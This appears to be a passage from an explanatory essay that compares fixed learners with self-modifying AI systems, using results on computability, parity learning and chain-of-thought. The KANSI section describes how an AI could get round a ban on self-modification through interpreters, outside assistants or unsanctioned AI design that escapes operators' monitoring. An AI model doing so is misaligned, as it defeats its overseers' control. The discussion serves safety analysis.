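This gives exponential growth. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $k = 10$ and a starting value of 1, $I$ reaches about 296 after 50 years. If the system contributes nothing, so that $\alpha = 0$, it reaches only 6. (These numbers illustrate the shape of the curve and nothing more, because Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance.)

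Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, for instance because the system makes the easy improvements first. If it rises linearly, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r},$$

and the growth rate approaches the constant $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. Growth is then roughly linear, even though the system is still improving itself. With $\alpha_o = \beta_o = 1$ and $\alpha_r = \beta_r = 10$, $I$ is back to 6 after 50 years. Benthall says that this is not a decisive argument, and he's right, since nobody has measured how recalcitrance changes. But it does show that feedback alone isn't enough for an explosion.

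According to Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky himself has raised the possibility of much weaker returns, with successive cycles of reinvested intelligence yielding only $\log(n) + \log(\log(n)) + \cdots$. If $n$ is a million and the logarithms are to base 2, the cycles yield about 20, 4.3, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1, and then nothing more. Yampolskiy adds that some problems, such as the game of checkers, have a perfect solution that cannot be improved. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists diminishing returns among the standard criticisms of rapid self-improvement, along with the difficulty of evaluating the changes.

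A fixed learner's growth can also compound. In Schaul's main example, an agent writes mathematical proofs, which ordinary software checks, and can state and save its own lemmas. It gets a reward for each new proof of a statement on a given list. As it saves more lemmas, it can prove harder theorems, and it may also learn to choose more reusable lemmas. The agent can do all this without changing its code. Schaul argues that in principle only the available resources limit such a process, provided that the feedback stays accurate and the agent keeps exploring widely enough. He regards self-modification as a further step with a higher ceiling, so he is less opposed to the fixed learner than his ceiling argument suggests.

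The compounding argument therefore depends on how the two kinds of feedback compare. Better knowledge can improve a fixed learner's choice of what to study, but it can't repair a learning rule that wastes most of the data. A rival that replaces the rule could grow much faster if the original is poor, but may gain little if it is already good.

### Programs that run out of steam

By 2007, researchers had been trying to build self-improving programs for half a century, and the programs kept stalling. Many in the field called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall thinks that two programs by Douglas Lenat came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts by following rules of thumb, and Eurisko could also revise its rules of thumb. Both seemed to work well at first and then stopped making progress. Eurisko is a problem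 for the view that self-modification is what these programs lacked, because it could change the rules that guided its discoveries and still stalled.

Hall thinks the obstacle is search. As a program builds more complicated structures, it has more possible next steps to consider, and eventually it can't find the good ones. He notes that evolution faces the same problem and should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that people might be able to adapt it for software.

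This fits Hall's idea of a threshold for unlimited self-improvement. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. Neanderthal technology stayed nearly constant for 100,000 years. But science has kept advancing and has no obvious upper bound. Hall finds this the most convincing evidence that the threshold exists.

He guesses that an average person may fall just short of the threshold and that the scientific community is above it. A single researcher can get stuck in one way of thinking, whereas a community can try many and keep what works. He therefore expects unlimited self-improvement to require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and any takeoff to be slower than many people imagine.

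Hall concludes too quickly that science has no limit, because a few centuries of progress can't show that. But if he is right, his best example favors the fixed learner, since scientists crossed the threshold without redesigning their brains. On his account, the key is having many learners with different biases, and copies of one fixed program could also differ through their training and experience.

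### What rewriting can't supply

Benthall also asks how much an agent could improve its predictions by rewriting its code. He imagines an agent that uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

Such an agent could calculate the result more accurately or faster, start with a better prior $P(H)$, or get better data. Accuracy can't go beyond a perfect calculation, and speed is limited by the hardware. Benthall argues that the agent can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever it assumes before learning from data. Only data has no known bound, and to get more of it the agent has to interact with the outside world.

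If an agent estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from 100 tosses, its typical error is about 5 percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point takes 10,000 tosses. If the agent knows nothing else about the coin, no rewrite of its code will give it that precision from only 100 tosses.

Benthall's argument is weaker for most real problems, where learners' calculations are far from perfect. Improvement must stop at perfection, but we don't know how far away that is. Two sorting programs on the same hardware, for example, can differ in speed by a factor of thousands. An agent could also use evidence from earlier tasks to choose better starting assumptions for new ones. Benthall would presumably count this as learning from data, but the agent might still do it by rewriting itself.

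A self-modifying learner still needs experiments and hardware, just as a fixed learner does. Where these are the main limit on progress, the fixed learner may lose little by keeping its code unchanged.

### When rewriting undermines learning

Self-modification can also make a system worse at learning. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that change themselves whenever they can prove that the change raises their immediate utility on the evidence they have. Such a change may make it harder for the agent to learn reliably from data. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility-learning tension.

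Their theorem uses a measure of flexibility called the *VC dimension*. For a set of yes-or-no rules, this is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule divides a line at one cutoff and labels points yes on one side and no on the other. These rules can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points yes, no, yes, so their VC dimension is 2. Rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ have VC dimension $d + 1$. Whatever the labels on ten different points, some rule of degree 9 fits them, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence about the eleventh.

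Let $\mathcal{G}$ contain every rule in every set of rules that the agent could reach through its own modifications. The theorem is that reliable learning is possible if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \le K \quad \text{for some finite } K.$$

"Reliable" here means that, for any margin and any probability below 1, some number of independent examples is enough, whatever their source, to bring the learner within that margin of the best rule in $\mathcal{G}$ with at least that probability. If the VC dimension of $\mathcal{G}$ is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source.

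The bound has to cover all the reachable rules together, because an agent that considers one rule at a time, so that each set has a VC dimension of zero, can still reach rules that fit any labels. Wang and colleagues also show how an agent can lose the guarantee step by step. If it can always add flexibility without fitting its current data any worse, and its utility includes a bonus for flexibility, it will keep accepting such changes forever. The bonus is a strong assumption, but they note that an agent without one can also cross the boundary if nothing caps its growth.

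This is a real drawback of raising Schaul's ceiling, since choosing among a wider range of possible rules takes more data. But the theorem isn't a reason to prefer fixed code as such. A fixed program that enlarges its network without limit also loses the guarantee, while an agent that changes only its optimizer, within a fixed set of rules of finite VC dimension, can keep it. A learner without the guarantee can still do well in practice. Large neural networks can often fit even random labels and yet do well on new data, because real data are much easier to learn from than the worst case.

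*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training. Human corrections are also a finite set of examples, so an agent whose flexibility has grown without limit might learn every correction and still fail to generalize from them.

Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard with two gates. A change must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new rules must stay within a family chosen in advance whose VC dimension is capped. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least some amount $\tau$. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes. The agent might raise its immediate utility by weakening the gates, so they must stay fixed, or any change to them must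 preserve the same cap. Even this self-modifying agent therefore has a limit that it can't rewrite.

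## The view that learning and self-modification cannot be cleanly separated

Some people doubt that we can tell whether a system has learned something or rewritten itself, though defenders and critics of the fixed learner both assume we can. They think the same change can count as either, depending on which part of the system we call the program and which we call its data. If they are right, a rule against self-modification may restrict a system much less than it seems to.

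### Programs as data

An *interpreter*, as in the universality argument, is a fixed program that carries out other programs stored as data. If $[\![p]\!](d)$ is the output of program $p$ on data $d$, then an interpreter $\mathit{univ}$ satisfies

$$[\![p]\!](d) = [\![\mathit{univ}]\!](p, d),$$

as Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, writes it.

A program can even obtain its own text. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved that for every program $p$ with two inputs, there is a program $p^*$ such that

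$$[\![p^*]\!](d) = [\![p]\!](p^*, d).$$

In other words, $p^*$ does whatever $p$ would do if someone gave it the text of $p^*$. Now suppose that $p$ makes some edit $e$ to the text it receives and then interprets the result. We get

$$[\![p^*]\!](d) = [\![\mathit{univ}]\!](e(p^*), d) = [\![e(p^*)]\!](d).$$

So $p^*$ behaves exactly like an edited version of itself, although none of its own instructions has changed. Kleene's theorem holds in every general-purpose programming language, so blocking a program's access to its own code doesn't prevent this. The program only needs some memory for the edited copy.

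Interpretation takes extra time, however, and nesting interpreters can multiply the slowdown. Jones describes an experiment in which Amtoft and colleagues used Kleene's construction to compute factorials. Their program called an interpreter, which ran a copy of the program, which called the interpreter again. Computing $n!$ this way required $n$ nested interpreters, and the time grew exponentially with $n$. If each level slows down the next by a factor of ten, six levels slow the program by a factor of a million. Amtoft and colleagues solved this by having the interpreter that was already running handle the inner calls. The time then grew only in proportion to $n$, though interpretation still added a significant amount. A fixed system that revises its stored programs many times should therefore run each revision directly on the original interpreter, so that the slowdown doesn't build up.

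### Two machines that differ only in where the program is

Computer scientists have worked out how much faster a machine can run if it can overwrite its program. They compare two idealized computers, each with an unlimited number of numbered registers that hold integers. A *random access machine* (RAM) keeps its program separate from the registers and can't change it. A *random access stored-program machine* (RASP) keeps its program in the same registers as its data, as most real computers do, so it can overwrite its own instructions.

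Elgot and Robinson (1964) introduced the RASP in *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages* and found that self-modification makes programs strictly more powerful when each instruction involves, roughly speaking, only a fixed, finite set of registers. A finite program made of such instructions can use only a limited number of registers if the instructions never change, but an unlimited number if it can alter the addresses in them.

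*Indirect* instructions remove this advantage. An indirect instruction looks up the number of the register it needs in another register, so a fixed program can reach every register too. *Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) includes these instructions in its RAM but not in its RASP, so a RASP program has to modify itself to do the same job.

Suppose register 50 contains 72, register 72 contains 9, and we want the machine to follow the pointer in register 50 and fetch the 9. On Cook and Reckhow's RASP, each instruction takes up two registers, one for a code number and one for an address or constant. Code 1 loads a constant into the *accumulator*, a working register. Code 2 adds the contents of a register to it, and code 4 stores it in a register. The program fills registers 0 to 9 with the numbers

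$$1, 0, \quad 2, 50, \quad 4, 9, \quad 1, 0, \quad 2, 0.$$

| Step | Instruction | Accumulator afterwards | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | Add register 50 | 72 | None |
| 3 | Store in register 9 | 72 | The last number changes from 0 to 72 |
| 4 | Load 0 | 0 | None |
| 5 | Add register 72 | 9 | None |

A program on a stored-program machine can rewrite its own final instruction from "add register 0" to "add register 72" before the machine carries it out. A random-access machine (RAM) does the same lookup with one indirect instruction, without changing its program. An observer who saw only the result couldn't tell which machine had produced it.

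Cook and Reckhow proved that this equivalence holds generally, with running times that differ by at most a constant factor. For any time limit $T(n)$ that is at least the input length $n$, a RAM can decide whether strings belong to a given set within time $O(T(n))$, meaning at most a constant multiple of $T(n)$, if and only if a RASP can.

To show that the RAM can simulate the RASP with a bounded slowdown, they wrote a fixed program that holds the RASP's registers in an array and repeats a short loop. The loop reads the next code number and address, moves its place marker forward by two, and carries out the instruction. When it reaches the instruction in step 3, it writes 72 into the tenth entry of the array, just as it would write any other data. In their listing, an addition takes nine statements, counting the loop's own test, and no instruction takes more than thirteen. This limit holds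 however many times the RASP program has rewritten itself. In the other direction, a RASP needs at most six instructions to simulate one RAM instruction.

Self-modification can still give a real speed advantage, though Cook and Reckhow's theorem limits it to a constant factor. Juris Hartmanis showed in 1971 that for some functions, which can be as hard to compute as we like, the fastest RASP programs must modify themselves.

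Self-modification may also save space. *On Self-Modifying Programs* (1972) examines flowchart programs with added instructions that alter the flowchart, and gives a method for turning any of them into an ordinary fixed flowchart. A flowchart with ten switches that it can flip, for example, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible settings, so a fixed flowchart can include a separate copy for each one. The fixed version does the same work but may be about a thousand times as large. The method fails for certain programs that can grow, because they have no final list of settings. A fixed learner with expandable memory doesn't have this problem, because its stored programs can grow while its code stays the same.

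These results make self-modification look much less important for capability than the term suggests, but they have two limits. First, the constant depends on the fixed machine, and is modest for an ordinary computer but enormous for a language model acting as an interpreter. Second, Cook and Reckhow's RAM runs a self-modifying program that someone has already written, while a learner would have to come up with the better program before it could store and run it.

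### A network that changes its own weights

In most neural networks, engineers write the rule that changes the weights, and training does not alter that rule. *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a recurrent network that can learn new rules for changing its own weights and apply them.

Every connection in this network has a binary address. Besides its normal inputs and outputs, the network has input units that receive its recent errors. One group of output units gives the address of a weight to read, and that weight's value arrives as an input at the next step. Another group gives the address of a weight to change, and a further unit gives the size of the change, $\Delta$. A network with 1,000 connections needs ten units for each address, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 addresses. Schmidhuber notes that one unit per weight would never work,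 because there would always be more weights than units.

The weights then change according to

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \mathrm{adr}(w_{ij}) - \mathrm{mod}(t)\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $\mathrm{adr}(w_{ij})$ is its address, and $\mathrm{mod}(t)$ is the address the network outputs. The function $g$ equals 1 when the two addresses match and is close to zero otherwise. If the network outputs the address of a weight of 0.8 and a change of −0.3, that weight becomes 0.5 and the others barely change. The network can also address the weights that produce the addresses, so it can change how it changes itself.

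The equation itself never changes, and neither does an outer learning rule based on gradient descent. After each training sequence, this rule adjusts the weights with which the network *starts*:

$$w_{ab}(1) \leftarrow w_{ab}(1) - \eta\, \frac{\partial E_{\text{total}}}{\partial w_{ab}(1)}.$$

Because $E_{\text{total}}$ is the total error over the whole sequence, the rule favors starting weights that change themselves in helpful ways. The program essentially discards the network's weights at the end of a sequence. Schmidhuber thinks that some fixed part is unavoidable: "There is no way of making everything adaptive". The system must always prefer algorithms that lead to better evaluations, and its designers can't let it change that preference.

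This network can be described in three ways. It's a fixed learner, since its code and gradient rule never change. It's also a self-modifying system, since its weights change during a sequence by a rule that the weights themselves determine. Or we could count the weights as part of the network's running state, since a fixed equation updates them at each step, much as it updates the activations. The fixed equations act like an interpreter, and the weights are the stored program. All three descriptions fit the same equations and predict the same behavior, so no experiment could distinguish them.

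Schmidhuber meant to show only that such a network was possible, not that it would learn well, and he reported no experiments. He warned that training could easily get stuck in poor solutions, and that the learning algorithm needs a number of operations per time step proportional to $n^2 \log n$, where $n$ is the number of connections. For a network with 365,156 weights, like the small text predictor that illustrates the layers of a learning system, $n^2 \log_2 n$ is about 2.5 trillion. Running a network of that size normally takes fewer than a million multiplications per character.

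### Yudkowsky's KANSI scenario

The wording matters in practice because some proposals for safe AI rely on preventing self-modification. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI), a page that sets out Yudkowsky's thinking, describes one in which people use algorithms they understand to build the first AI powerful enough to change the world's course. The AI doesn't modify itself extensively, and its advantage might come just from running on a very large computing cluster. Yudkowsky imagines something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computers that can solve protein folding and build nanotechnology while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on.

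Building an AI that doesn't improve itself would make several safety problems much simpler. One is *reflective stability*, which means that a system's goals and safeguards survive when it changes itself. But the AI would miss out on any capability it could have gained through self-improvement. Nobody knows how large those gains would be or when they would come, so a known-algorithm non-self-improving (KANSI) project might lose to a less careful one. Yudkowsky gives this as one reason MIRI doesn't confine its research to such designs.

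He also warns that intending to build a non-self-improving AI doesn't ensure that it will stay that way. People can't modify the basic functions of their brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently from how their brains do it, so they built calculators. An AI that would prefer to think differently might also build outside aids. Its operators would have to supervise it constantly to catch this, and might still miss some cases. He therefore thinks even a KANSI project would need research on reflective stability, to limit the gap between how the AI thinks and how it would prefer to think.

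The AI researcher Steve Omohundro makes a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He imagines designers who give a system a "revulsion" to changing its own machine code. A better version could still achieve the system's goals more effectively, so the system would look for ways to get the same benefits without triggering the revulsion. It might build improved versions of itself as separate systems, put new algorithms into outside assistants and call on them when needed, or hire someone else to do the work. It might also add an interpreted layer on top of the machine code, which it could reprogram freely. This is essentially the construction that Cook and Reckhow proved slows a program by only a constant factor.

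Both warnings depend on what the system is trying to do and what it can affect. AlphaZero can only choose moves in a board game, so it can't build a calculator, and for systems like it the line between learning and self-modification is clear enough. The line is less clear for a system that can write and run programs and has goals that better programs would help it reach. A very capable general learner would probably be such a system.

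### Christiano's objection

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the KANSI idea in the comments on Arbital. He sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. Researchers already use powerful software to develop AI, and he expects these tools to improve until human involvement no longer helps. Along the way, the tools might increase or reduce people's understanding of the systems they build. If people can control a KANSI system, he doesn't see why letting it help with AI design would make control a different kind of problem.

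Christiano then tries to reconstruct Yudkowsky's worry, which, as he understands it, is that AI systems might become extremely good at making AI more capable before they are much help in making it controllable. He notes that the difficulty would come from this uneven ability, not from the problem of controlling the AI tools themselves. One response would be to develop AI more slowly using weaker, less efficient systems, and to coordinate against anyone who would use something better. Christiano considers such plans hopeless unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is dire.

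He also considers the possibility that a slow, careful project's own AI starts designing new systems without permission. He replies that if an AI is doing things its operators don't want, they have already lost control of it. The extra systems would make a real difference only if they could become powerful very quickly.

Yudkowsky replies that this kind of scenario worries him, and that aligning an AI is generally harder than making it powerful. He cites Eurisko, which managed some self-improvement but left every problem of control to its creator, Lenat. He expects AI systems that create AI algorithms to help "not at all" with alignment. Christiano isn't convinced. He thinks the biggest difference between capability and control is likely to be that people can test whether a new AI is more capable, but may have to rely on human judgment to tell whether it is well controlled, and that judgment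 could become slow, expensive or inadequate. This might make AI less helpful with control than with capability, but it doesn't follow that AI would be no help.

Yudkowsky accepts that someone could define a neural network undergoing gradient descent as "improving itself", but he thinks gradient descent doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. He wants to rule out improvements by AI that would make important parts of the system very hard to understand or stop existing methods of inspection and control from working. KANSI is useful only if a well-funded organization can do without such improvements and still keep ahead of smaller competitors.

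### Code changes and human understanding

Yudkowsky's answer replaces a question about code with one about people's understanding, and the two can have different answers. Another commenter on Arbital imagined an AI that starts with a set of features for describing its data and gradually replaces them with better ones. The commenter thought such a system might reach general intelligence, and asked where it would fit in the scheme. It doesn't rewrite its code, so it counts as a fixed learner, but its result on Yudkowsky's test depends on whether people can understand the new features.

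| Change | Does the system's code change? | Do people understand the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A program replaces its sorting routine with a faster one from a textbook | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers train a language model on more text | No | Only partly |
| Schmidhuber's network learns a new way to change its weights | No | Probably not |
| A program replaces its learning rule with one that nobody has studied | Yes | No |

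Language models are an awkward case for KANSI because their engineers know the training algorithm completely but understand much less of the learned program. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI's internal representations would be "reasonably transparent and known", but knowing the code doesn't guarantee this. A system could therefore meet the literal definition of KANSI and still lack the property that was supposed to make it safe.

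A system that can store and run programs can get most of the benefits of rewriting itself without changing its original code, so forbidding it to change that code does little to limit its capability. To prevent this, people would have to restrict which programs it may store, run or pass on to other systems, and this would also restrict what it can learn.

Fixed code still helps people who have to understand the system. A method for inspecting a neural network often depends on the network's architecture, so researchers may have to start again if the system replaces that architecture with one of its own. Christiano accepts that keeping the same designs for longer can make control easier in some respects, but he sees this as a modest gain in safety that reduces efficacy. His estimate seems about right for a learner whose workings are already obscure. The gain could be larger if researchers had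 inspection methods that worked well on one architecture, because a rewrite could make those methods useless.

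## Can training find the programs a network is able to run?

A system that can store and run programs may gain little by rewriting its own code, but it still needs good programs to store. Defenders of the fixed learner expect training to find them. Critics expect a fixed learning rule to miss many programs that the network could run, and a simple puzzle about odd and even numbers shows that this can happen.

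### The parity puzzle

Someone secretly picks a subset of the positions in a string of $n$ bits. The label of a string is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets labeled strings and must predict the labels of new ones.

With 50 bits, there are $2^{50}$ possible subsets, or about $10^{15}$. A wrong subset gives the right label for a random string half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong subset is left is at most $2^{50}/2^{60}$, or about one in a thousand, so 60 examples contain enough information to solve the puzzle.

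Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can extract it. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter. Suppose the strings have three bits, and 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0:

$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0 \pmod 2.$$

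Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $s_3 = 1$, because −1 is odd. The second then gives $s_2 = 0$, and the first gives $s_1 = 1$, so the subset is positions 1 and 3. With 60 equations and 50 unknowns, the method takes at most about 150,000 single-bit operations.

This puzzle is much harder to solve by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights that each improve the predictions a little. Here, an almost correct solution predicts no better than random guessing. Suppose the subset has 20 positions and a network computes the parity of 19 of them. The missing bit is 1 in half of all strings, so the network is right exactly half the time.

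Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, measure this lack of partial credit. If labels are +1 and −1 and we draw two functions $F$ and $F'$ at random from the possible ones, their *cross-predictability* is

$$\mathrm{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_X\, F(X)F'(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

The inner average is 1 if the two parities are the same and 0 if they differ, so CP is the chance of drawing the same parity twice, $2^{-n}$. For 50 bits, whatever the network computes, its correlation with the hidden parity is typically no more than $2^{-25}$, or about 3 in 100 million. Detecting such a weak correlation against random variation takes about $2^{50}$ examples, so the learner does no better than trying every subset.

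Their theorem covers gradient descent that averages the gradient over all possible inputs, adds a little random noise to each update, and keeps the step size and gradients within exponential limits. For large enough $n$, no network of polynomial size, whatever its starting weights, beats chance by more than $2^{-n/10}$ in fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps. If $n = 1{,}000$ is large enough, that is about $10^{30}$ steps. For $n = 50$ the formula gives only 32 steps, so the correlation is a better guide to our puzzle than the theorem.

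Small subsets are easier to find. If the learner knows that the subset has only three positions, there are 19,600 candidates, and gradient descent can find the right one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one or a few examples at a time, learns parities near the computational limit.

Most practical tasks also reward partial solutions. A network that recognizes only cats' ears will identify cats better than chance, and a chess program that has learned only the values of the pieces will win some games. Computer programs are often more like parity, since a program with one wrong line may be as useless as no program. The difficulty of learning parity is therefore a fairly good warning that networks may struggle to learn algorithms, though it is a poor model of how they learn to see.

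### Gradient descent as a way to run other learners

Averaging hurts gradient descent here because it mixes the information in different examples. When stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example, the details of that example can survive in the weights, and Abbe and Sandon prove that this makes a large difference.

If an algorithm can solve a learning problem with accuracy $\alpha$ in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then some network of polynomial size, with specially chosen starting weights, reaches almost the same accuracy under stochastic gradient descent. The gap in accuracy shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The starting weights don't depend on which function the network has to learn, so the same network can solve every parity puzzle of a given size.

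The construction builds the other algorithm into the starting weights. The updates write information from the examples into a part of the network that serves as memory, and the rest of the network runs the algorithm on that information. For parity, the network could run Gaussian elimination. With $t$ examples, the construction tolerates errors of up to $1/(n^2 t)$ in the update to each weight.

This rules out the simple argument that fixed learners fall short because gradient descent is too weak a rule to do what better learning algorithms do. But the designer has to supply the better algorithm. Abbe and Sandon point out that the designer could instead build in a general procedure that learns whatever is learnable within a given polynomial limit. The network would then run something like the universal search programs, with their enormous constant factors.

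Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, designed a network that finds the learning algorithm by itself. Its first layer is a memory with one row for each training example. Every layer above it applies the same small network to each three-by-three patch of a grid. One such layer can carry out one step of a Turing machine, because a step changes only the tape near the machine's head. The small network's weights serve as the machine's rule table, so their number depends on the length of the program and not on the amount of data.

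The training works like this:

1. The program sets the weights of the small network at random and leaves them alone.
2. Stochastic gradient descent changes only the memory layer. Each update copies one example into its own row.
3. The network runs whatever program its random weights happen to encode, and produces predictions.
4. The program starts again with new random weights, many times, and keeps the version that does best on separate validation data.

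With enough restarts, the result is nearly as accurate as any learning program that is short and runs in polynomial time. The theorem gives the chance that one start does as well as a given program with $s$ states as at least

$$s^{-c s^2},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Even if $c$ were 1, a program with ten states might take $10^{100}$ restarts. (Goel and colleagues put the number of restarts at $s^{c's}$, with another constant $c'$, which is smaller than the theorem's probability would suggest.) They say plainly that their constants are much too large for practical use.

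Gradient descent does only the copying in this design, and random guessing finds the program. The compute required grows exponentially with the length of the program, as in Levin search, but doesn't grow with the size of the puzzle. So the theorem shows that a fixed neural network can discover Gaussian elimination in principle, which supports claim (a), unlimited capability in the limit. It gives very little support to claim (b), capability well above human level with feasible resources, because a practical learner has to avoid blind guessing.

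### Learning from written steps

A teacher can make the puzzle easy by writing out the intermediate steps. Each example could include a running total that shows, after each position, whether the number of 1s so far in the secret subset is odd or even. The learner then has to decide, for each position, whether the total changes when that bit is 1, so it faces 50 questions with two possible answers each instead of one question with $10^{15}$.

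Malach (2023) turned this into a general theorem in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. The theorem covers very simple models that choose each next token by a weighted sum of the previous ones. For any function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which such a model efficiently learns to approximate the function. The texts contain the intermediate steps of the computation, and their length is polynomial in the machine's running time.

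A teacher can write fewer steps if each one combines more bits, but each step is then harder to learn. For 50 bits, the tradeoff looks like this:

| Most bits combined in one step | Steps if all 50 bits are in the subset | Candidate subsets for the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 13 | 2.4 million |
| 10 | 6 | 13 billion |
| 50 | 1 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |

Malach also trained a network with 775 million weights, but without the attention layers transformers use, to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that showed the intermediate steps. It got 96.9% of unseen problems exactly right, while GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, got 5.3% without such training. The comparison is old, and the network had trained on three quarters of all possible pairs, so the result shows the value of written steps more than any general skill at arithmetic.

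In Malach's theory, the model may learn a different rule for every step, so longer computations need more examples. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, instead use one rule throughout, as a language model does when it applies the same weights to every token. They show that a learner can then pick up any Turing machine with $S$ states from its written steps, in polynomial time, with about

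$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(3S \ln(6S) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate we are willing to accept and $\delta$ is the chance of doing worse. For 100 states, an error of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 385,000 examples, whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion.

The learner only has to fill in the machine's rule table. If a written step shows the machine in state 7, reading a 1, writing a 0, moving left and entering state 12, the learner knows one of the table's 300 entries. Once it has seen all the entries it needs, it can run the machine on new inputs.

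For these machines, the same number of examples would be enough even if the learner saw only the final answers. The hard part is computing a rule table that fits those examples. Joshi and colleagues prove, for a related class of simple predictors, that no polynomial-time method can learn from final answers alone, under a standard assumption about the hardness of learning circuits. The written steps make the computation feasible, as they do for parity.

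A long solution has many places to go wrong, and one wrong step spoils it. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that one might therefore expect longer solutions to need more examples. For broader classes of predictors, the bound of Joshi and colleagues does grow slightly, with the logarithm of the number of steps. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, remove even that with a simple method. They train several predictors on random resamples of the data and choose every token by majority vote. For solutions of a million steps and a 1% chance of failure, 28 predictors are enough. The vote works because most of the predictors are right at each step, though different ones may be wrong at different steps. With two possible tokens, the number of examples needed is proportional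 to

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the possible next-token rules, the same measure of flexibility that limits self-modifying agents.

These are strong results for a fixed learner with a good teacher. They assume that someone can supply the written steps, that every step is correct, that a single available rule produced all the steps, and that new problems resemble the training problems. Malach admits that such data might be costly or impossible to get, and nobody can write the steps for a skill that nobody has yet. For such a skill, the learner would have to try its own steps and keep those that lead to correct answers, as AlphaZero did with its own games. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) cites newer theoretical work on how reinforcement learning helps such models and on whether a model can learn to check chains of reasoning.

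### Inputs longer than any in training

If a learner has found the right program, the program should work on longer inputs than those it trained on. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) used this as a test in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the kind of memory they require, from a fixed number of states, through a stack, to a tape the machine can read and write anywhere.

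These are the percentages of symbols that the best network of each kind got right on five of the tasks. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent network with a stack | Recurrent network with a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of the whole string | 100 | 100 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a string | 62 | 61 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicating a string | 50 | 58 | 53 | 53 | 100 |
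| Binary addition | 50 | 56 | 54 | 53 | 100 |
| Binary multiplication | 50 | 53 | 52 | 53 | 59 |

(The first task has no secret subset, so it is much easier than the parity puzzle.)

More training data didn't help the networks with the wrong kind of memory, even when they fitted the training strings perfectly, but adding a stack or a tape did. Delétang and colleagues suggest that scaling up may have hard limits. For these tasks, the result supports critics of the fixed learner, because the solution was a change of architecture. But a designer could include the tape from the start, and the experiment didn't require a network to add one itself.

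The transformers in the main experiment also had to produce the whole answer without writing any intermediate steps, a handicap that modern language models don't have. Delétang and colleagues trace some of the transformers' failures to the way they represent position, because positions beyond 40 gave the network inputs unlike any it had trained on. The failures show that this training procedure didn't find suitable weights, but they don't prove that none exist.

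Later work has narrowed the gap. The machine that He and Wu built, with its counter made of rings, solved the duplication and addition tasks. In 2025, Nayoung Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer in rounds. In each round, it solved slightly longer problems than before and then learned from its own solutions. It went from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers without a change of architecture. This is good evidence that a fixed learner can extend a skill by producing its own training data, though slightly longer addition problems are only slightly harder.

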